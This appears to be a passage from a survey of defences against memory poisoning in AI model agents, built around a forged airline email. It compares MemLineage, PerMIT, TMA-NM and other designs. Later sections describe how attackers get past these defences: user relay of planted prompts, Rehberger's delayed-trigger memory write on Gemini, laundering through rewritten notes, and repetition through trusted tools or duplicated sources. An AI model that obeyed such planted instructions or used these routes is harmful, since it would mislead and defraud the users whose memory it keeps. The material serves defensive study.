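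1. The user, the assistant or a tool signs the entry with a cryptographic key when writing it. The harness adds the signature to a log that makes later changes detectable, and deleting an entry leaves a record in the log.
2. The harness links the new entry to the older entries that were in the context. Each link has a weight from 0 to 1 for how much the older entry influenced the new one.
3. The new entry takes the worst label among the older entries whose links are strong enough.
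4. On retrieval, the harness verifies the signature and attaches the label to the text.
5. Before a sensitive tool call, the harness checks which sources may supply each argument.

The signature shows who wrote an entry, but not what the writer had read. If the assistant summarises the fraudster's email, the summary carries the assistant's valid signature, but the links show that the assistant had read the email.

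MemLineage numbers its levels from 0 for trusted to 3 for external, so a higher number means less trust. For an entry *c* with parents *p*, link weights *w* and a threshold *τ*, the rule in step 3 is

*level*(*c*) = max { *level*(*p*) : *w*(*p*, *c*) > *τ* }

Ouyang and Hou prove that an untrusted label survives any number of rewrites if every link on the path has a weight above the threshold. This follows directly from the rule, since each strong link passes the label to the next entry. However, the system may not give those links enough weight.

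A second language model can estimate the weights. Suppose it gives the first link 0.9 and each further link 70% of the one before. The weights are then 0.9, 0.63, 0.44, 0.31 and 0.22. With a threshold of 0.3, the label survives four rewrites and disappears at the fifth. A higher threshold makes the system less safe, because more links fall below it.

By default, an entry without a strong link to any parent counts as trusted, so a missed link can turn the hotline into trusted memory. An operator can distrust such entries instead, but the harness would then also refuse sensitive actions based on notes the user wrote herself, because those notes have no parents.

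In the safest and simplest weighting, the harness gives every entry in the context a weight of 1, so the label never weakens. The main tests used this setting, but it brings back the original problem because any tainted entry the assistant retrieves also taints what it writes next.

### MemLineage's results

The main evaluation used scripts instead of live models and covered three attacks: a planted entry with no valid signature, a poisoned entry that reached memory through an accepted route, and a harmful entry that the assistant wrote itself while summarising outside text. An undefended agent failed against all three. Checking signatures alone stopped only the first, while MemLineage stopped all three. These scripted tests show that the mechanism works as designed, but they don't measure how often a real attack would succeed.

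The tests with live models were small. The assistant summarised an outside document in one session and used only the summary in the next.

| Model | Trials per condition | Attacks that succeeded, no defence | Attacks that succeeded, MemLineage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 20 | 25% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 10 | 20% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 0% | 0% |

With so few trials, the 95% confidence interval for MemLineage's zero on GPT-5.3-Codex extends to 16%, and on GPT-5.4 mini it extends to 28%.

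Ouyang and Hou also ran six attacks on banking tasks from AgentDojo. One succeeded against the undefended agent, and none succeeded with MemLineage. When they made the agent trust instructions in tool output, all six attacks succeeded without MemLineage and none succeeded with it. AgentDojo has no persistent memory, so these runs tested the check on tool calls within one session.

The paper's most useful comparison for a low-integrity tier involved 13 sensitive actions in contexts that mixed trusted and untrusted material. A rule that treats the whole context as untrusted allowed none of the actions to be completed as the user intended. Checks on individual arguments allowed nine to be completed as intended and blocked all 13 of the attacker's values.

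Part of that improvement came from repairing tool calls. In one case, an outside note gave a different payee from the one on a user's trusted bill. MemLineage replaced the false payee with the bill's and let the payment continue. For the airline passenger, the harness could replace the fraudster's number with the airline's real hotline if that was already in her trusted memory. If the false number were the only one, the harness would have to refuse or ask her.

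These results come from scripted cases that the researchers designed. The repair works only when the designer has defined which source may supply each argument. A bill is an obvious source for a payee, but few everyday memories have such a clearly authoritative source.

### Revoking a source

Tainted memories that were stored rather than blocked may need to be removed later, and labels make this possible. If the passenger discovers that the email was forged, the harness can use the recorded origins to find everything that came from it. Deleting only the email would leave the departure time, the hotline and any travel summary in memory.

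The ClawMMU design, which Hu and colleagues have not implemented, includes a method for this. Each piece of memory has a counter that starts at zero and goes up by one when its owner revokes or corrects it. An entry derived from other entries stores the current counters of all its sources, direct and indirect.

Suppose the email's counter is 0 when the assistant writes the travel summary, and the summary records that number. When the passenger reports the forgery, the harness raises the email's counter to 1. The next time the harness retrieves the summary, it finds 0 in the record and 1 in the current list, so it no longer trusts the summary's label. Summaries that did not draw on this email remain valid.

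The harness checks each copy when someone uses it, so it doesn't have to find every copy on the day of the report. This covers old search indexes and caches. It also covers checkpoints, which are saved states that an agent can return to, as long as the current counters are stored elsewhere. Otherwise, restoring an old checkpoint would also restore the old counter and make the forged email valid again.

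As described, the harness treats a revoked entry as newly arrived outside content instead of removing it. The entry can't supply an argument for a sensitive action, but the model may still read it. A designer who wants the hotline out of the assistant's answers should also keep revoked entries out of the context. Revocation can't undo a payment or message the assistant has already sent. Hu and colleagues list this limitation as an open problem.

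According to the researchers' comparison, TMA-NM and MemLineage both keep labels across sessions, but neither revokes derived memories. ClawMMU is also stricter because it treats the language model itself as an untrusted source. Every memory the model writes stays at the lowest trust level until the owner approves it. This would include the seat preference if the model wrote the note, whereas the passenger's original message would have full authority. The researchers plan to measure attack success, speed and the number of approvals users must give, but have no results yet.

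### Compared with refusing the write

A low-integrity tier keeps information that a write block discards. If the assistant saves a flight time from an email, the passenger can ask a week later when her flight leaves, and a later message from the airline can confirm or correct the time. If she confirms it herself, the assistant doesn't have to find the original email again.

In return, the harness has to apply the restriction correctly every time it retrieves the entry. A write block only has to work once, before the hotline reaches storage, whereas a low-integrity tier keeps the hotline in storage for as long as the entry exists. A single retrieval path that doesn't apply the restriction can then expose it.

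The label may have to last for years. The developer needs to preserve it through any changes in that time, which might include moving memories to another database, merging duplicates, changing the model that summarises them or letting another product read them. Storing the original source as well as the trust level is safer, because the developer may later find that a supposedly trusted tool was passing on strangers' text. The harness could then recalculate the affected labels from their sources.

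Biased answers are the more serious weakness because they can occur even when every label is correct. TMA-NM, PPMF and MemLineage all let the model read tainted entries for ordinary questions, and their guarantees apply to actions. Prioritizing actions is reasonable for an assistant that can make payments, but it gives much less protection to a user who acts on the assistant's advice herself.

Showing the origin next to the answer should help, but it relies on the user noticing and understanding the warning. Opaque handles give stronger protection against bias, because the planner can't repeat or reason from text it hasn't read. But if the harness displays the hidden entry on request, the passenger still sees whatever the fraudster wrote.

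### The airline email in a low-integrity tier

The assistant saves all three items. If the harness records the seat preference directly from the passenger's message, it can store that entry as trusted. The departure time and the hotline go into the low-integrity tier, with the email recorded as their source.

A week later, she asks for help with rebooking, and the harness retrieves all three. What happens next depends on the design:

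- Under the four-clause policy, the assistant can tell her the departure time, but it can't send any email for the rest of the session.
- With argument checks, it can email the airline at an address from trusted memory, but it can't text her details to the hotline.
- With opaque handles, it can keep its sending tools and display the saved time, but it can't use that time to decide which connection she would miss.

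If she asks only for the airline's phone number, the assistant can give her the fraudster's number under the first two designs. A carefully designed interface would add that the number came from an unconfirmed email. With the write block, the assistant would have no number to give, and she would have to look it up.

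## Endorsing untrusted content before it becomes trusted memory

A departure time in the low-integrity tier stays restricted until it is endorsed. The passenger can endorse it by confirming the time, and a harness could also accept endorsement from another model, a trusted source or other users. Attackers have good reason to target endorsement because it is the only step where a stranger's text can legitimately gain authority.

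### Declassification and endorsement

Research on information flow pairs endorsement with *declassification*, the deliberate release of secret information. Few useful programs can fully meet noninterference, whether for secrecy or for integrity. A login page reveals something secret whenever it rejects a guess, because the visitor learns that the guess wasn't the password. The page also needs endorsement, which relaxes integrity instead of secrecy, because it has to accept the visitor's untrusted guess as something it may act on.

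In *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness*, Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic (2006) added an `endorse` operation to a small programming language. It returns its input unchanged and raises only the integrity label. They intended it for cases where the security policy doesn't depend on which value the attacker picks. In their example, an untrusted customer chooses which of two confidential items to buy. This determines what the seller reveals, but the seller accepts either choice as long as the customer pays.

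The guarantee called *qualified robustness* treats an endorsed value as if it could be anything. *A Calculus for Flow-Limited Authorization* (2021) points out that this is fairly weak, because it ensures only that some of the program's possible runs satisfy the security condition. Even so, it suggests asking, before endorsing a memory, whether the user would be safe if a stranger had chosen any value of this kind. The user would mostly be safe with an airport gate but not with a bank account, so the harness should demand more evidence for the account. *Attacker Control and Impact for Confidentiality and Integrity* (Askarov and Myers, 2011) develops a security condition for "checked endorsements", where a program tests a value before raising its label.

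### Who chooses, and who vouches

An attacker must not decide what gets endorsed. In the language that Myers and colleagues designed, the attacker's code can't use `endorse`, and trusted code can use it only where untrusted data has not influenced the program's path. Their checker rejects a program in which one attacker-controlled variable determines whether the program endorses another.

An ordinary assistant easily breaks this rule. After it reads the airline's email, the hidden line can make it ask, "Shall I remember the airline's hotline?" The passenger is then answering a question the fraudster chose. A designer can prevent this by using a planner that requests endorsements without having read the email, or by letting only the passenger start an endorsement, for example by selecting the time in the message and pressing a button.

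Untrusted data also can't vouch for itself. The words "verified hotline" in an email are no evidence about the number, and nor are ten more emails that repeat it. Louck uses this idea to explain *transparent endorsement*, which Cecchetti, Myers and Arden (2017), in *Nonmalleable Information Flow Control*, introduced. Their formal condition is actually about secrecy. In simplified notation, a program may endorse a value *v* only if

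writers(*v*) ⊆ readers(*v*)

In other words, everyone who could have written the value must also have been able to read it. Cecchetti and colleagues illustrate this with a sealed-bid auction. Bob can't see Alice's bid, but he submits "Alice's bid plus one" as his own. If the auctioneer endorses that value, Bob always wins by the smallest possible margin.

A planted email could similarly tell the quarantined model to take the "booking code" from the passenger's private notes. If she endorsed the result, one of her secrets would enter trusted memory labeled as the airline's code. Transparent endorsement would forbid this because the sender could not have read the value. It would not block the fraudster's hotline number, which he already knows, but the broader rule against self-vouching does cover that case.

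The theory is unfinished. Myers and colleagues called the relation between declassification and endorsement unsettled. *The Duality of Information Flow* (2026) describes a useful form of endorsement that restricts untrusted influence, something no earlier work had achieved.

### PerMIT's confirmation gate

PerMIT has a single point of endorsement, which Jiang and colleagues call the gate. The planner sees only an opaque handle for the airline's email. If the passenger asks the assistant to remember the new departure time, the procedure could run as follows:

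1. The planner asks the quarantined model for the time and receives a handle, even if the search found nothing.
2. The planner asks the gate to confirm the handle for a particular target. The target can be a named tool or "reasoning", which lets the planner read the value but not pass it to a sensitive tool.
3. The harness looks up the exact text behind the handle and displays it with its source and the passenger's original request.
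4. If she accepts, the harness creates a trusted copy of the displayed text for that target. If she refuses, the planner learns only that she refused.

The email itself stays in memory as untrusted. PerMIT never changes a label in place, so approving the time can't raise the trust level of anything else in the message. Nobody can alter the approved copy afterwards.

Showing the passenger her original request helps her notice the hotline. If the hidden line makes the quarantined model return "To rebook, call 555-0100", she sees that sentence next to her request for a departure time and has good reason not to endorse it. The comparison wouldn't help if she had asked for a phone number.

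### Action Integrity and Reasoning Integrity

Jiang and colleagues prove two theorems about this design. *Action Integrity* covers calls to sensitive tools, such as the one that sends email. For every call to a sensitive tool *t* and every argument *v*,

*v* ∈ *Typed* or (*v*, *t*) ∈ *Confirmed*

*Typed* contains the exact values the passenger has typed. *Confirmed* contains the value-tool pairs she has accepted, either for this call or earlier. The assistant therefore can't text the fraudster's number unless she typed that number or approved it for the messaging tool.

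*Reasoning Integrity* covers the planner's behaviour more generally. It compares two runs, ρ₁ and ρ₂, that start from the same trusted state and have the same typed messages, schedule and random choices. Their untrusted content may differ completely, so one could contain a genuine email and the other a forgery. Let DT(ρ) be the display transcript, which records everything the gate displayed and every decision made there. Let Beh(ρ) be the planner's operations, tool calls and replies. Then

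DT(ρ₁) = DT(ρ₂) ⟹ Beh(ρ₁) = Beh(ρ₂)

This theorem requires the same behaviour only when the transcripts match, whereas noninterference would require it whatever the email contained. So if a forged email changes what the planner does, the transcript must change too. An investigator can look for the manipulation in the transcript without searching every message the assistant has read.

Both theorems assume that the harness labels sources correctly, never alters stored text and displays values faithfully. Action Integrity also assumes that when the user accepts a value, she intends the assistant to use it with that tool.

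The researchers checked the proofs for the single-user case with Lean 4, a program that verifies each step of a formal proof. Their paper is a preprint. They provide the proof files only on request, so outsiders can't freely repeat the check.

Jiang and colleagues' tests of other defences also showed that a correct proof doesn't guarantee a correct harness. The four-clause policy by Das and colleagues has a proof too, but with the model GLM-5 it let through two of 20 attacks in each of two memory designs. Jiang and colleagues traced this to a programming error: the search tool marked the session as tainted in one record, but the sending tool checked another.

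### What an approval leaves open

An endorsement in PerMIT certifies that content is authorised, not that it is true, so neither theorem rules out the passenger approving a false departure time. That false time can then influence the assistant's later answers.

An approval can also remain valid after the task it was given for. PerMIT records the value and the tool, but not the task, the date, the value's position in the tool call or the other arguments. Suppose the passenger wants to send her sister an airline support address that came from an email. She confirms the address as the message body, which approves it for the email tool. Weeks later, the assistant could use the same address as a *recipient* and send it the passport number she once typed. Both values would pass without another confirmation, although she never reviewed the combination.

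In TMA-NM, Louck ties the user's authorisation to one specific action. The authorisation covers the tool, value, amount and time, and includes a one-time code to prevent reuse. If an attacker swaps the payee after approval, the authorisation becomes void. This is safer than PerMIT's reusable approval, but the user has to approve more often. In PerMIT, the user needs to approve each value only once per tool, as long as the harness keeps the confirmed copy.

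### Summaries written by the assistant

The gate protects the passenger only if it displays what the harness will store. Many coding assistants instead show a description the model wrote when they ask for approval. Weng (2026) argues in *What You Approve Is What Executes* that such a description is a poor basis for consent, because an attacker who controls the model also controls the description. In the "Lies-in-the-Loop" attack, a compromised agent describes a harmless action and runs a different one, or adds padding until the dangerous part scrolls out of view. The vendors who received reports of the attack considered it outside their threat models.

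Memory writes are vulnerable in the same way. After reading the fraudster's email, an assistant could ask, "Save your updated flight details?" when the pending entry also contains the hotline number. If the passenger agreed, she would endorse a number she had never seen.

Weng calls the missing property *consent integrity* and sets out four conditions. For a memory write, they would mean:

- The harness creates the display from the entry itself, not from the model's description of it.
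- The display includes every fact that matters for security, such as the entry's source and any older entry it would replace.
- The model can't draw on the confirmation screen, cover it or answer for the user.
- The harness stores exactly the entry that the user approved.

Memory entries should be easier to display faithfully than the commands that Weng studied, because a note is already readable text, while a command may need decoding before anyone can tell what it does. The harness would still have to reveal invisible characters and make sure no line at the bottom of a long entry is hidden.

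Weng's prototype flagged all 22 attacks in a set he had built himself, while an approver who relied on the agent's description would have accepted every one. The prototype did less well on independent data. It let through 10.0% of 1,330 documented ways to abuse ordinary Unix programs without a warning, and it marked 87.0% of 28,798 normal commands as impossible to inspect. A longer list of trusted programs would reduce those interruptions but let more abuse through. The prototype also doesn't implement the protected confirmation screen or ensure that every action passes through the check. The results therefore support the four conditions more strongly than they support any existing way of meeting them.

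### Four possible endorsers

The user is the obvious endorser, but a designer could also use another model, independent trusted sources, or many users together. The table shows how each option would work for the false hotline and the true departure time, assuming the passenger has asked the assistant to remember the airline's number and the departure time.

| Endorser | False hotline | True departure time |
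|---|---|---|
| The user | May accept it, unless she looks up the real number | Will probably accept it |
| A second model | May accept it, since it fits the request | Will usually accept it |
| Two independent trusted sources | Won't support it | Will support it if both have the new time |
| Many users | May accept it if few of them check | May be too slow to confirm it before the flight |

The passenger knows best what she wanted the assistant to remember, so PerMIT and TMA-NM both give her approval a lot of weight. She is a less reliable judge of facts, because she often knows no more about the hotline than what she read in the email. Her approval turns the fraudster's claim into a trusted memory without adding any evidence for it.

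A second model can compare the value with the request with little effort from the user, and it would have a good chance of rejecting an instruction to forward private mail. But it cannot distinguish a false airline number from a real one without an independent record. It also has to read the attacker's text, so a phrase such as "confirmed by the airline" could lead it to approve the value, in effect basing the endorsement on the untrusted data itself.

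Louck avoids this with TMA-NM's elevation rule, which requires at least two independent trusted sources to support the value, such as an internal registry and a confirmation from a bank. Repeated emails or copies of one web page don't count, however many there are. Requiring two sources also limits the damage if an attacker compromises one of them, and a designer can require more.

For the departure time, the sources could be the airline's booking system and the airport's schedule. Using both would add little assurance if the airport copied the airline's data, because an error in the airline's data would appear in both. Many personal facts, such as a friend's new address, don't have two trusted sources. For these facts, TMA-NM falls back on the user's approval of the specific action.

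PerMIT's community tier lets users share endorsements. An entry becomes "community-confirmed" for a tool once enough different users (ten in the tested setup) have accepted its exact content for that tool. Later users can then skip the confirmation. A valid rejection freezes the process and sends the entry to a panel of up to 31 later users. Twenty acceptances from the panel clear the entry, and 12 rejections remove it.

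Jiang and colleagues derive an upper limit on the chance that a poisoned entry gets through in one attempt. If every honest reviewer catches it with probability *q*, the limit is

*P* ≤ (1 − *q*)ᴺ⁻ᶠ + Pr(*X* ≥ *m* − *s*)

Here *N* is the number of acceptances needed, and *f* is the number of identities the attacker controls, of which at most *s* can sit on the panel. *X* is the number of honest panel members who accept the entry, and *m* is the number of acceptances that clears the entry. With *N* = 10, *f* = 2, *s* = 1, *m* = 20 and *q* = 0.6, the limit is about 0.9%. Most of that limit comes from the panel, so requiring more acceptances at the gate soon stops helping.

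A panel could fail to stop a false hotline if *q* is low. If only one reviewer in ten checked the number, the first term alone would be 0.9⁸, or 43%, and the panel would almost certainly approve the entry. Reviewers could also make the same mistake for the same reason. The researchers found in simulations that such correlated errors increase the risk, and they recommend choosing reviewers with different models and from different groups of users.

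The researchers' main evidence comes from five billion simulated attempts in which they set the reviewers' accuracy themselves. In a simulated community of 120 users, sharing reduced the number of approvals required from each user by an average of 2.36, or 38%. The researchers also submitted 12 entries containing injected instructions to communities of AI agents, and none became community-confirmed. Those entries were direct injections, so the test provides little evidence about whether a false but plausible phone number would be confirmed.

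### PerMIT's results on Trojan Hippo

Jiang and colleagues tested the gate on the Trojan Hippo benchmark by Das and colleagues. They placed a poisoned email in untrusted memory, then started another session. Besides letting the assistant run normally, they had the harness extract an address from memory and try to pass it to the email tool. They counted an attack as successful if the resulting call contained the attacker's address.

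The table compares five kinds of endorser. One accepted everything, and an "oracle" always made the right decision, as an ideal user would. The other three were the assistant's own model and two small Qwen models. The table gives three percentages for each endorser: attacks that succeeded, the average score on seven groups of useful tasks, and harmless confirmation requests that it refused.

| Endorser | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GLM-5 | Kimi-K2.5 | GPT-5.4 |
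|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 / 97 / 0 | 10 / 93 / 0 | 10 / 91 / 0 | 0 / 89 / 0 |
| Oracle | 0 / 97 / 0 | 0 / 93 / 0 | 0 / 91 / 0 | 0 / 89 / 0 |
| Assistant's own model | 0 / 93 / 13 | 0 / 88 / 9 | 0 / 91 / 13 | 0 / 83 / 14 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0 / 87 / 17 | 0 / 83 / 23 | 0 / 78 / 26 | 0 / 79 / 21 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0 / 83 / 19 | 0 / 84 / 8 | 0 / 71 / 32 | 0 / 84 / 13 |

The endorsers were only partly responsible for the zero attack success rates. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted every attack even without a defence. On Kimi-K2.5, up to 80% of attacks succeeded with no defence, and PerMIT reduced this to 10% even with a gate that accepted everything. Most of the protection must have come from other parts of the system, such as keeping untrusted text away from the planner. The quarantined model also sometimes returned clean text, so the endorser had nothing harmful to catch.

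The samples were small as well. The paper gives a sample size, 20 cases per configuration, only for its tests of other defences. If the PerMIT tests used the same number, a 10% success rate means two successful attacks, and a 0% rate is compatible with a true rate of up to about 16%. Three other models also had no successful attacks with the oracle or any model endorser.

Mistaken refusals were the main drawback of using a model as endorser. The larger Qwen model wasn't consistently better than the smaller one, and it lowered Kimi-K2.5's score on the useful tasks by 20 points. A developer would therefore need to test each endorser with the assistant it will serve.

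On three of the assistant models, the researchers also counted confirmations during 120 harmless checks. The gate requested 98 to 125 confirmations, or about one per check, and the models acting as endorsers refused 8 to 37 of them. No people took part, so these figures don't show how quickly or accurately a user would decide.

Action Integrity assumes that a user's acceptance reflects what she intends. That assumption fails if she has stopped reading the confirmations, because she is then no different from the endorser that accepts everything. The tests on GLM-5 and Kimi-K2.5 show that some attacks would get through in that case.

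The researchers didn't search for attack text tailored to the model endorsers, and they list this as an open question. Their measure counts only private data sent to the attacker, so an assistant that repeated the false hotline to the passenger would have scored zero.

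## How attackers get around the rules

If the passenger reads the fraudster's number and types it into a chat herself, the harness receives it as her own words. Origin rules depend on outside text arriving through an outside channel, but the number arrives through hers. Other rules fail if planted text can take effect later, a rewritten note no longer shows its source, a trusted tool repeats a stranger's words, or several agreeing sources trace back to one attacker.

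### When the user carries the text

In user relay, the attacker gets the user to deliver the planted text by pasting it, retyping it or clicking a link that fills in a message. Microsoft (2026) found ordinary companies doing this to promote themselves. A company puts the link behind a "Summarize with AI" button on its website or sends it by email. The link opens the reader's assistant with a message already written, which asks for a summary and also asks the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source.

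Microsoft's researchers reviewed links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days. They found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies in 14 industries, including health, finance and legal services. All of the companies were real businesses, and one sold security products. The most aggressive prompts tried to store whole passages of marketing copy. Free tools generate the buttons, and their makers advertise them as a way to "build presence in AI memory".

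These figures count attempts. Microsoft doesn't report how many people clicked or how many assistants stored the text, and it notes that results varied between assistants and over time. In several cases, its own Copilot no longer behaved as earlier reports had described. The search covered only links sent by email, so it would have missed a button that appeared only on a website. Still, these companies were trying memory poisoning on real customers, which goes beyond researchers' demonstrations that it was possible.

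Microsoft also points out that many of the promoted sites have comment sections, and that an assistant that has stored a site as authoritative may give extra weight to whatever strangers write there.

If the harness labels text by the input box it came from, relay defeats most of the origin rules:

- The session flag stays unset, because no untrusted tool has run.
- CaMeL and FIDES treat the message as the user's request, so their planners can save its contents as trusted.
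- A harness that stores only the user's messages will store this one.
- TMA-NM gives the entry the user's full authority.

PPMF limits the damage somewhat because it would class the relayed text as user history, which can't authorise a purchase without a recorded confirmation. But that requirement doesn't stop a company that only wants the assistant to recommend it.

The write block sometimes does better than value tracking here, largely by accident. Many of the promotional prompts ask the assistant to open a page and remember something. If the assistant opens the page first, the harness sets the flag and refuses the write. CaMeL would allow the write in either order, because every word of the entry appears to come from the user.

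An assistant can guard against attacks through links and pasted text by recording how text entered the input box and treating it as external until the user endorses it. Microsoft also advises security teams to look for links to assistants that contain words such as "remember", but a company can evade this filter by rewording its prompt.

That repair doesn't work for retyped text, because the application receives only keystrokes. The write block also encourages retyping, since the passenger has to open a new session and type in the real departure time to save it, and she can carry over the hotline number in the same way. A harness could search the emails she has recently opened for any number she types and show her where it appeared. That might prompt her to check the number, but the harness can't detect whether she already has. Only an independent record, such as the airline's own contact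 page, can show that the number is false.

The main tests of memory defences don't cover relay attacks, in which the attacker persuades the user to pass on the attacker's instructions. Das and colleagues assume a trusted user whose messages the attacker can't change. Louck assumes that the attacker doesn't control the channel through which the user authorises actions, and Xu and colleagues exclude cases where the user is tricked into giving a real confirmation. The low attack rates in their papers therefore don't apply to relay attacks.

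### When planted text waits for a later message

Some harnesses block sensitive tool calls only while the model is handling untrusted content. This works only if the content stops influencing the model when the turn ends. An attacker can get around the block with a delayed trigger, which is a planted instruction for the model to make the call on a later turn, after the user says something she was likely to say anyway.

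Rehberger demonstrated this on Google's Gemini in February 2025. The OECD's incident monitor lists the case as *Hackers Exploit Prompt Injection to Corrupt Google Gemini's Memory* (2025). Gemini generally didn't call certain sensitive tools while processing untrusted data, and this restriction seemed to cover its memory tool. PromptRiskDB's *Planting Instructions for Delayed Automatic AI Agent Tool Invocation* describes the restriction as limited to the turn in which the data arrived.

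Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation* explains how Rehberger got around Gemini's block on memory writes after exposure to untrusted content. A user uploads a document and asks for a summary. Hidden text in the document makes Gemini include a condition in its summary that lets an ordinary reply from the user trigger a memory write. The summary ends with a harmless question. When the user answers it, Gemini treats the answer as the user's request to save the planted information. In Rehberger's test, Gemini stored a false age and false beliefs, and repeated the age when he asked.

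He reported the memory attack in December 2024, more than a year after reporting the underlying technique. Google rated both its likelihood and its impact as low. According to Fudzilla, Google told Ars Technica that the attacker had to trick someone into summarising a malicious document and then into triggering the planted text, and that Gemini's memory had only a limited effect on a session. Gemini also showed a notice whenever it saved a memory, so an attentive user could delete the entry.

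Google was right that the attack needed the user's participation, but it didn't need much. People routinely ask assistants to summarise documents from strangers and then answer a follow-up question. The low impact rating also depends on what the assistant can do with its memory, and would be hard to defend if the assistant used stored facts to send messages or make payments.

Google had responded to earlier attacks of this type by restricting how Gemini displayed links, which closed the known route for leaking data. Techzine reports that Google took no further steps against delayed tool calls. As with OpenAI's fix to its macOS application, attackers could still plant facts in memory that didn't leak data.

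A flag that lasts for the whole session resists delayed triggers because the harness blocks memory writes regardless of which turn the planted text came from. For example, the airline's email might tell the assistant to save the hotline once the passenger gives a certain reply. If the passenger gives that reply later in the same session, the flag is still set and the harness blocks the write.

| When the assistant tries to save the hotline | Check on the current turn only | Session flag, stored with the chat | Session flag, lost when the chat closes |
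|---|---|---|---|
| While summarising the email | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| After her reply in the same chat | Allowed | Refused | Refused |
| After she reopens the chat the next day and replies | Allowed | Refused | Allowed |

In the last row, the harness reloads the old summary with the rest of the conversation. This puts the planted condition back in the context, but the new session starts with the flag unset. The attacker doesn't have to plan for this. He only has to write a condition that won't have been met by the time the user returns. The harness closes this gap by storing the flag with the transcript.

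CaMeL and FIDES resist delayed triggers as long as the planner never reads the planted condition. In a chat with several turns, this means keeping the assistant's earlier answers away from the planner if they quote the email. Otherwise the planner would read the condition in the conversation history on the next turn.

Rehberger recommends asking the user to confirm every sensitive tool call once untrusted data has entered the context. The confirmation has to be separate from the conversation, because in the Gemini attack the user said yes to a different question.

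Planted text can also take effect in a later session. Louck put up to eight unrelated sessions between the planting and the trigger. Attacks on undefended agents still succeeded 51 to 61% of the time, and none succeeded against TMA-NM, whose labels don't expire.

The malicious email can also stay in the inbox, where the assistant may open it again in a later session. A write block can't prevent this kind of attack, because nothing has to pass through memory. This may explain why, in tests by Das and colleagues, 5% of attacks on Gemini 3.1 Pro still succeeded under the write block with two of the memory designs. The rate was also 5% for an assistant with no memory and no defence. The researchers' four-clause policy can stop the attack because it prevents a session from sending email after it has read the inbox.

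### When rewriting hides the origin

Assistants rarely store an email word for word. The model might save an airline's message as "User's contact for rebooking", followed by the hotline, with no mention of the email. A rule that checks only the note's text can't detect that it came from an email. The write block still stops the note, because the harness checks the flag for exposure to untrusted content rather than the wording.

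Louck gives a definition that separates the two kinds of rule. Let *D*(*x*) be the trust level that a defence gives to an entry *x*, and let *τ* be any change an attacker can bring about without real approval from a trusted source. The defence is *malleable* if, for some *x* and *τ*,

*D*(*τ*(*x*)) > *D*(*x*)

An attacker can raise a memory entry's trust level by getting it rewritten, repeated or copied. Rewriting can change a content filter's result, because that result depends on the text, but rewriting within the session can't change a session flag, which doesn't depend on the text.

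Xu and colleagues measured how often rewriting outside content as a memory hides where it came from. They gave six language models records of tasks in which an assistant had read outside content, and asked each model to write a useful memory. The laundering rate is the share of attacks in which the memory presented outside content as the user's history, a saved workflow or something like a confirmation. The attack success rate is the share in which that memory later led to the unauthorised action. The table covers 96 attacks per model, based on AgentDojo's tools.

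| Model that wrote the memory | Laundering rate | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.958 | 0.052 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.990 | 0.083 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.000 | 0.104 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.000 | 0.490 |
| Llama3-8B | 1.000 | 0.125 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.969 | 0.052 |

Nearly every memory lost the record of its origin, but most didn't lead to the harmful action. This isn't necessarily reassuring, because legitimate actions based on Qwen2.5-14B's memories mostly failed too. The summaries probably left out details that any action would have needed. A model that writes fuller notes could be more useful to both the user and the attacker. In the researchers' synthetic scenarios, laundering rates ranged from 0.867 to 1.000 and attack success rates from 0.267 to 1.000.

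The researchers probably raised the laundering rates by asking the models for helpful memories without asking for sources. The models were also small. But asking for sources didn't solve the problem, since an assistant can read "according to a web page" and still act on the rest of the sentence. When the researchers told the models to mention where information came from, with no other defence, attacks on the synthetic scenarios succeeded 96.7% of the time with Qwen2.5-3B and every time with Llama3-8B.

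Pulipaka and colleagues tested larger models, some in designs where a separate memory manager reads the conversation and decides what to keep. Their attack planted a false preference or belief in 54.2% to 86.4% of attempts on five of the six assistant models, and in 13.6% on the sixth, Claude Sonnet 4.6. These figures count every stored false memory, whether or not its wording hid the source. A planted claim can therefore survive being passed to a second model. A write block stops this route only if the memory manager also checks the session flag.

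Limits on the form of a memory can fail in a similar way. Das and colleagues cut every stored entry to 80 characters, expecting that a planted instruction would no longer fit. They then let an automated attacker search for shorter wording. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the limit reduced successful attacks from 80% to 20% with Mem0 and from 85% to 30% with retrieval over past conversations. With an explicit list, the rate stayed at 85%. A false hotline fits within the limit without being shortened.

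PPMF, TMA-NM and a correctly implemented value tracker resist rewriting because they record the origin first and copy it to derived entries. MemLineage resists it reliably only when every entry in the context passes on its label.

### When a trusted tool repeats the text

An attacker can also make untrusted text appear trusted by passing it through a tool that the harness trusts. Suppose the passenger's assistant reads the email and then saves the hotline in her company's trusted contacts service. When the assistant looks up the airline the next week, the number comes back from a trusted source.

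The write block works in the original session because the flag is already set. In the later session, the block fails if the contacts service is on the trusted list, because reading from it doesn't set the flag. The assistant can then save the hotline as a trusted memory. CaMeL and FIDES have the same weakness if the designer labels the service's output as trusted.

Tracking how one entry derives from another does little to stop attacks through a trusted tool, such as the contacts service, because the new memory really did come from that tool. In a test with three models, Louck compared two versions of a derivation rule, one that allows an action when its origin is unclear and one that refuses it. The stricter version cut the success rate of attacks through the assistant's own summaries from 78% to zero, but attacks through a trusted tool succeeded 74% of the time under both versions. The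 stricter version also refused every legitimate action whose origin was unclear.

TMA-NM's rule for tool output doesn't catch the stored hotline either, because next week's request contains only the airline's name. The harness would have to taint the contact record when the assistant creates it, or treat the service's free-text fields as untrusted every time. The first option is better if the harness controls the service, because it leaves the passenger's other contacts usable.

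### When the attacker supplies the agreement

Some defences give more weight to a claim if several memories support it. An attacker can exploit this by planting the same claim several times. For example, a fraudster might send three emails from different addresses, each giving the same fake hotline number, and a rule that counts matching entries would count the hotline as well supported.

The write block isn't affected, because it refuses the third copy for the same reason as the first. Under a strict memory policy, CaMeL and FIDES also refuse all three. A low-integrity tier holds if it never raises an entry's level for agreeing with other untrusted entries. TMA-NM ignores the repeated emails too, but it then depends on knowing which trusted sources are independent. Louck tested what happens when an attacker takes over some of them, again with three models:

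| Sources the attacker controls | Sources required | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| One | Two | 0% |
| Two with separate data | Two | 67% |
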